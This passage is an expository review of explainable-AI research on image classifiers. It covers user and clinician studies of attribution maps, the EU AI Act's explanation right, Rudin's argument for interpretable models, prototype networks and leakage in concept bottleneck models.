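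Each worker saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per classifier, then chose the classifier that would work better in the real world. The researchers tried two explanation methods and two ways of choosing the documents, with 100 workers for each combination. Workers were good at choosing the better classifier in all four groups, and did best when LIME produced the explanations and submodular pick, LIME's procedure for finding a varied set, selected the documents.

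In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each looked at ten explanations of ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the 50 that followed, which produced 250 final classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds with submodular pick, the workers had removed about 200 words, and accuracy had risen on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. At least half the workers agreed on 174 of the words.

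These are real achievements for people without technical training, but it is less certain how much of the credit belongs to the explanations. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that neither experiment had a group without explanations or a test of statistical significance. Workers who saw only the documents and predictions might also have picked the better classifier, although it is hard to see how they would have known which words to delete.

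The task also suited lay users because it used text. They know what a highlighted word means and can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, which makes the second and third premises easy to satisfy. When an explanation highlights a patch of an image, they have to guess whether its colour, shape or texture affected the classification.

### Predicting what an image classifier will do

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people predict a classifier's output for new images. Their 64 participants had technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning. The classifier was a convolutional network that detected objects in photographs, and the maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each of 14 new photographs, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat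 or a horse. Half of the participants also saw maps next to the examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so the map couldn't reveal the answer.

People who saw maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't and 50% for guessing. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). Maps had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their predictions.

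Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. Those figures probably cover only the people who saw maps, because they fit that group's overall score. If so, people without maps correctly predicted only about 30% of the misses, and the maps helped mostly with predicting misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their experiment wasn't designed to compare types of error.

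The maps also changed which features people thought about. When participants listed the features they believed the network was sensitive to, those that a map could highlight, such as legs or outlines, made up 83.9% of the lists from people who saw maps and 54.6% of the lists from people who did not. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. Focusing on what a map can highlight is helpful if the network relies on legs, but it could be harmful if the network relies on brightness or blur, which have no location for a map to mark.

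Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test, with 1,150 crowd workers and three pairs of classes. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. While studying, some participants also saw attribution maps and others saw only the images and labels. A third group saw maps of what stands out visually in each image, computed without the classifier. This control tested whether people pay more attention when they have something extra to look at.

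The three tasks differed in difficulty. One was a version of the husky and wolf problem, in which the classifier relied on the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that a standard classifier often confused. For huskies and foxes, half the labels were wrong, so knowing the animals wasn't enough to predict them. These are the shares of labels that people predicted correctly in the last session:

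| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Labels and control map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Labels and plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Labels and SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Labels and Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

To compare tasks, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who saw maps by the accuracy of those who saw only labels. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is that of a person who studied the same images without maps, then

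$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

In the husky and wolf task, Grad-CAM's utility after 15 images is 84.1/62.9, or about 1.34. This is the best result for attribution maps in any of these studies, and it shows that lay users can learn from maps how a biased classifier behaves. Extra attention can't explain the improvement, because the control maps didn't help.

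Over the three sessions, maps from SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and plain gradients significantly improved predictions for leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which regions influenced the classifier but not which properties of those regions mattered. If a map highlights the ears in both classes of fox, the viewer still has to work out which property of the ears matters. Maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. But the comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

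They also compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test. The methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. A map can therefore be faithful to the classifier without helping people, although deletion scores measure faithfulness imperfectly.

### Telling right labels from wrong ones

Someone who can predict a classifier's label may still not know whether it is correct. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to judge whether labels were correct. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and the classifier's confidence in it. Most also saw either an attribution map or the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, according to the network. One group saw maps from a program that finds the most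 prominent object without using the classifier.

The researchers ran the test on ImageNet photographs, which show a wide variety of objects, and on photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had subtly altered them to make the classifier fail. These are the average shares of correct judgements:

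| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score, made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds, as did the similar images. Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Two-thirds of the labels in the collection were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the average scores for dogs.

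The results are more favourable for ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in the full data set. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a map did 6 to 8 percentage points better than the rule. But the prominent-object maps, which contain no information about the classifier, were among those that produced this gain. They may have helped people find the object they had to judge.

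When classifying dog breeds, people who saw only the confidence score, or the score and a map, did worse than the automatic rule. Most participants could recognise everyday objects but not 120 breeds, so the third premise did not hold. A map that highlights a dog's head does little to help someone who doesn't know how a Gordon setter's head differs from a mountain dog's.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tried to exclude participants' prior knowledge of the classes by hiding their names. It recruited 950 crowd workers for 19 small studies of several kinds of explanation, mostly using photographs of bird species. When participants saw one Grad-CAM map at a time, they judged 72.4% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. If people behaved this way in practice, using the maps to decide which predictions to accept would lead to fewer mistakes than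 accepting them all only if the classifier was right less than about 54% of the time.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier's own choice was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. The maps for correct predictions evidently looked more convincing, but when the classifier was wrong, the maps gave people almost no help in finding the right answer. This is a harsh test, because a real user would know the name of the proposed species and could look it up, but it isolates what the map itself contributes.

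### Feeling that one understands

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate their understanding of the explanation method on a five-point scale. The average was 3.7 after an introduction and 3.8 after the task. It fell to 3.5 after participants learned their scores, which several said were lower than they had expected. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to put fine-grained numbers on vague concepts, since their answers can differ greatly. That is a reason to treat small differences in ratings with caution, but the criticism doesn't apply to the task of choosing among four species.

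People value explanations even when they gain little from them. Participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. They were therefore willing to give up the most accuracy where mistakes would be most serious. This could be sensible if explanations helped them catch those mistakes, but the same experiments suggest that explanations seldom would.

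Interviews can show what people hope to do with an explanation. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) is an interview study of people who use Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users varied widely in their knowledge of birds and AI, and the researchers showed them mock-ups of explanations the app might offer. These people had a real use for the app, unlike crowd workers judging species they had never heard of. But reactions to a mock-up can't show whether an explanation would help someone notice a misidentified bird.

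### Clinicians

Doctors and nurses know which evidence is legitimate, so the third premise should be easier to satisfy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, Jabbour said regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, but nobody had shown that they did.

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They assessed nine patient descriptions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. MDedge reports that 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heatmaps in the style of Grad-CAM. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

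Clinicians who saw the standard model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). That gain is the combined effect of predictions and explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

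The explanations should have exposed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that responded to low bone density in patients over 80. The heatmap highlighted the bone, so the first premise held, and clinicians presumably knew that low bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia. Either they didn't recognise the highlighted area as a warning, which would be a failure of the second premise, or they recognised it and followed the prediction anyway, which would be a failure of the fourth. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

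More recent evidence supports this result. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with a total of 861 clinicians, nearly half of them published in 2025. For each outcome, they counted the studies that had measured it directly and those that found a clear benefit:

| Outcome | Studies | Clear benefit |
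|---|---|---|
| Understanding, often self-rated | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice, often self-rated | 22 | 20 |
| Resisting wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

Higher trust is a benefit only if the model is reliable, so the first four rows are less encouraging than they look. The count for diagnostic decisions also includes studies that compared using AI with explanations to using no AI. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The review counts this as a benefit, but nearly all the improvement came from the predictions. The maps added 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that doctors changed because of the maps got worse.

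Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinical practice or something close to it, and their results conflict. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while interpreting chest X-rays for COVID-19, but their diagnoses did not change. Another reported significantly better diagnoses at three medical centres. It is unclear from the review which result is more typical. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias.

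There is little evidence on whether explanations help people resist bad advice from an AI, and most of it suggests they do not. In one study of ten clinicians, participants followed the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions. In another, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numbers. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe.

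When 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of explanation, they often understood less than they thought. Doctors surveyed by their hospital about a new heatmap could therefore rate it as clear while misreading it.

Some favourable studies can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so a person who followed all the advice without thinking would get a perfect score.

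The problem also occurs outside image classification. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people decided on loan applications using either a dashboard of explanations or an assistant that answered questions about the AI's advice. People relied on the AI more in some conditions, but not always more appropriately.

### What seems to help

Similar images from the training data often work better than attribution maps, at least when people can see how those images differ from the new one. Nguyen and colleagues describe a photograph of a bee-eater that the classifier labelled "lorikeet". Real lorikeets in the training data had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake without knowing either species. The researchers found the same advantage among 11 people with training in machine learning. The six who saw similar images were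 right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, though the groups are too small to be sure of the difference. When two dog breeds look almost alike, similar images can make a wrong label more convincing.

Counterfactual explanations show a version of the image changed just enough for the classifier to label it differently. In the most rigorous experiment in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 118 people without medical expertise saw either counterfactual images or maps from LIME or LRP. Those who saw counterfactuals reported more trust and satisfaction and did better on measures of understanding. These results don't show that they would have noticed more wrong diagnoses.

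Two studies in the review reduced over-reliance by making doctors compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and its ten participants became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the system. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because doctors have to weigh the alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted region. These designs address the fourth premise directly, but both studies were small.

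Explanations that use named concepts can tell people which feature mattered in a highlighted region, which an attribution map doesn't show. In studies of prostate MRI, ten radiologists found attribution maps hard to interpret and of no clinical use. Seven others, using interactive explanations based on medical concepts, reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately. The studies differed in design, so their results aren't directly comparable. But in a study of six clinicians, explanations that used concept scores and typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

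Showing uncertainty is easy because a classifier already produces a probability for each label. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people judging adversarial photographs of dogs did best when they saw only the confidence score, because every added picture tended to make them accept the wrong label. But a classifier can give a wrong label a high confidence score. Only two of the 51 medical studies examined explanations based on uncertainty.

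Practice also seems to help, though few experiments have isolated its effect. In Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task, people who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6% of labels correctly after five examples and 85.7% after ten. People without maps also improved, from 55.7% to 66.2%. Much of the gain therefore came from seeing more of the classifier's labels. Training for doctors could use the same approach and include cases where the classifier is wrong, since people can't learn to reject bad advice from examples that are all correct.

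### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of an AI system. The right covers certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including systems for hiring, education and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 would not normally apply to software that reads X-rays, because such software usually counts as high-risk as a medical device rather than through Annex III.

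Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether anyone can fully use the right it grants before December 2027.

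An attribution map alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. Suppose a university uses software to monitor an online exam, and the software flags a student for cheating. A map that highlights the student's left hand doesn't show whether the software responded to a phone, a shadow or the position of the fingers. It also can't show whether a teacher reviewed the recording or how much the flag counted in the final decision. A written statement that the software flagged an object in the student's hand, and that a teacher watched the recording and identified it as a phone, would come much closer. The university would still have to check that the flag depended on the object, for example by removing the object from the image and running the software again.

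## The case for classifiers that are interpretable by design

If attribution maps are hard to verify and use, one alternative is to build classifiers that people can follow directly. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for doing this wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone. She argues that post hoc explanations can't be wholly faithful, that partly wrong explanations are dangerous when the stakes are high, and that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists.

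### Can an explanation be faithful without being the model?

Rudin argues that an explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation may predict the model's outputs well but rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history, rather than race itself. If so, the linear model would imitate the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

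But a short explanation can leave things out without stating anything false. In the earlier wolf example, the statement that covering the snow lowers the classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.1 is exactly true, although it leaves out the trees. Rudin's reasoning applies to LIME's surrogate, which approximates the classifier, but not to a measured change in the score. She suggests calling many post hoc explanations "summaries of predictions", a term that can also describe explanations that are true but incomplete.

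An explanation of a single prediction can be complete. Rudin notes that a large logical model can have a small explanation for each case. A decision tree with 200 endpoints might label a patient after five questions, and those five answers fully explain the label.

### When a partly wrong explanation is dangerous

An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Anyone looking for faults also has to check two models, the original and the explanation, instead of one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative could be too many.

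Incomplete explanations can also mislead. Rudin shows two attention maps for a photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the map look like a reason for that label.

How much harm a wrong explanation does depends on how people use it. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis because of a convincing but wrong heatmap may harm a patient, while an engineer who uses the same heatmap to decide what to test next loses a few hours. A standard that allows no errors would also rule out interpretable models, since they make wrong predictions too. People can misread models that are interpretable by design, so these models need user tests like those in HIVE, which covered prototype networks as well as heatmaps.

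### Does an equally accurate interpretable model exist?

Rudin's third premise rests on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error that the user will accept, the set is

$$R = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \}$$

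Many different models often fit a finite data set about equally well. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

Rudin's evidence from tables of data is strong. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy far more. She therefore rejects DARPA's assumption that accuracy and explainability conflict.

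This premise is hardest to support for images. Single pixel values, unlike the columns of those tables, mean nothing to people. A large Rashomon set can also consist entirely of opaque models, such as the six image-authenticity networks that Re Depaolini and Hasson tested. Even if a simple model exists, people may not be able to find it. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her main evidence that it need not reduce accuracy on images is a type of network she helped to develop.

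### How a prototype network classifies a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network trained to recognise 200 species of birds. It compares patches of a new photograph with prototypes, which are stored patches from training photographs. Each species has ten prototypes.

A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of at least 128 numbers in each cell. The program then measures the distance $d$ between each cell's list and each prototype's list, and converts it into a similarity score:

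$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For each prototype, the classifier uses only the most similar cell. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to the prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. By the formula, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With just these two prototypes, the scores would be:

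| Species | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow | 1 × 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 | 3.23 |
| Brewer's sparrow | 1 × 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 | −0.53 |

The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on identifying a species by ruling out others. If those weights were exactly zero, the scores would be 3.95 and 1.45.

Training also has to make the prototypes correspond to real patches. The first stage pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that a user can look at it.

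Unlike the weights of a LIME surrogate, the similarity scores are part of the classifier's own calculation. But the convolutional layers that produce the lists of numbers are as opaque as those in any other network. The location is also approximate, because the program finds it by enlarging the 7-by-7 map of similarities, and the numbers in one cell can depend on pixels far outside the corresponding square of the image.

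### Similar to the network, but not to the eye

A person who sees two matching bird heads will assume that the network responds to what makes them look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on three ProtoPNets with different convolutional layers.

In one experiment, they took correctly classified photographs in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then changed the pixel values in the relevant patches by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. In their main example, the prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had previously had with the head. The networks still named the species correctly.

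In their other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The networks then found strong matches in compressed test photographs, but the similarity dropped sharply for uncompressed versions that looked almost the same. Accuracy fell too, which suggests that the networks had learned to use the traces of compression, although the explanation would still show a pair of similar-looking birds' heads.

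The JPEG result is the more serious problem. A user may become suspicious when a head is matched to a stomach, because the match looks wrong, but a matching pair of heads doesn't reveal that the score depends on the file format. As with blur and sepia, the cue has no location, so a prototype can't show it.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate. More recent designs try to avoid that loss of accuracy. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves a trained network unchanged and learns a fixed list of prototypes from its features. In a test that alters parts of the image irrelevant to the prototypes, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, while ProtoQuant's fell by 1.7 points with a convolutional network and 0.35 with a vision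 transformer.

Stability doesn't make the prototypes meaningful to people, though. Purity measures how consistently a prototype matches the same labelled part of a bird. ProtoQuant scored 0.47 on test images, almost the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46. PIP-Net, a 2023 design that uses a finer grid, scored 0.93. The method in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) can repair individual prototypes. It split one prototype, which had matched both heads and wings, into two. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

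### Concept bottleneck models

A prototype shows the user a patch without saying which property of it matters. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes such a model as two functions:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The function $g$ turns an image $x$ into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs", and $f$ predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. The models in that study made about as many errors as ordinary networks. A radiologist who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. But someone has to label the training images for every concept as well as for the final answer, according to the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023).

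The concept scores can also carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose that when an X-ray shows bone spurs, $g$ gives it a score of 0.91 if it comes from one hospital and 0.93 if it comes from another. If patients at the second hospital tend to have worse arthritis, $f$ can learn to predict severe arthritis from the extra 0.02, while the explanation would still list only bone spurs as present.

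*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. A model that used graded concept scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

Rounding may not always be enough. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. A long list of concepts creates another problem. If an image's features were just two numbers, $a$ and $b$, the meaningless "concepts" $a + 2b$ and $3a - b$ would be enough to recover both. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves more generally that enough random concepts preserve the information needed to separate the classes. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts'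 names mean anything.

High accuracy can even be a warning sign. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts. If the best achievable is 80% and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is six percentage points. The extra accuracy comes from information hidden in the model's concept values, so correcting a concept by hand can overwrite that information and make the prediction worse.

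Designs that describe each concept with a list of numbers have more room for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests that they may be less interpretable than the original design for this reason. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. A standard model scored 0.052 and one with lists of numbers scored 0.098. A third model scored only 0.002, but this is not reassuring because the model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

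### Accuracy on current benchmarks

In 2018, switching to ProtoPNet cost up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on birds, although it improved two of the six networks that Chen and colleagues tried. The gap is now often smaller. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, fix the positions of the prototypes in advance and train the network to match images to them. These are their results and those for ProtoQuant:

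| Images and network | Source | Ordinary network | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Carretero and colleagues | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Janusz and colleagues | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Dogs, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Carretero and colleagues | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Dogs, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Janusz and colleagues | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Janusz and colleagues | 80.9% | 77.9% |
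| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large | Janusz and colleagues | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Janusz and colleagues | 80.7% | 80.1% |

OPAL beats the ordinary network on birds, but that network reached only 84.2%, while the same architecture reached 88.4% in the other study, which is higher than OPAL's result. The gap between the two studies' baselines is larger for cars. Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.9% to 84.3%, while Janusz and colleagues report 89.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two studies trained their networks differently, so OPAL's gains may partly reflect weak baselines.

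Accuracy also depends on how long an explanation the user will accept. ProtoQuant classified 87.8% of bird images correctly with its full list of prototypes. With only ten per species, accuracy fell to 67.2%, though further training brought it back to 86.1%. A fair comparison would use the version whose explanations are short enough for a person to read.

These results support a modest form of Rudin's third premise. Adding prototypes to an image classifier now lowers its accuracy on these benchmarks by between zero and about three percentage points. But the layers beneath the prototypes remain opaque, and identifying birds, dogs and cars is not the kind of high-stakes decision her argument is about.

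### Why people still explain models after training

Many classifiers are already in use, and post hoc methods can explain them without changing them, which is why Mumuni and Mumuni describe these methods as unobtrusive. A hospital that replaces its classifier with an interpretable one has to validate the new one from the beginning, and an explanation of the new classifier can't show why the old one made a particular diagnosis last year. ProtoQuant is a compromise that replaces only the last part of a trained network, but the result is still a different classifier.

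Some companies keep their classifiers secret. A regulator or journalist who can only submit images and read the scores can't rebuild such a model, but can cover parts of an image and see how the scores change. Rudin instead proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither rule would help someone who has to examine a secret model today.

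The case for post hoc methods is strongest in debugging, because an imperfect clue is enough to prompt an experiment. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. A heatmap that highlights the word doesn't need to be wholly faithful, because an engineer can erase the word and see whether the network's output changes.

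This only works for cues that the map highlights. As the experiments with blurred backgrounds showed, a classifier can be unreliable even when its map highlights nothing suspicious. Running the experiment also takes time, which a doctor deciding about one patient usually doesn't have. Rudin's argument is strongest in such cases, provided that an interpretable model of equal accuracy exists for the task.
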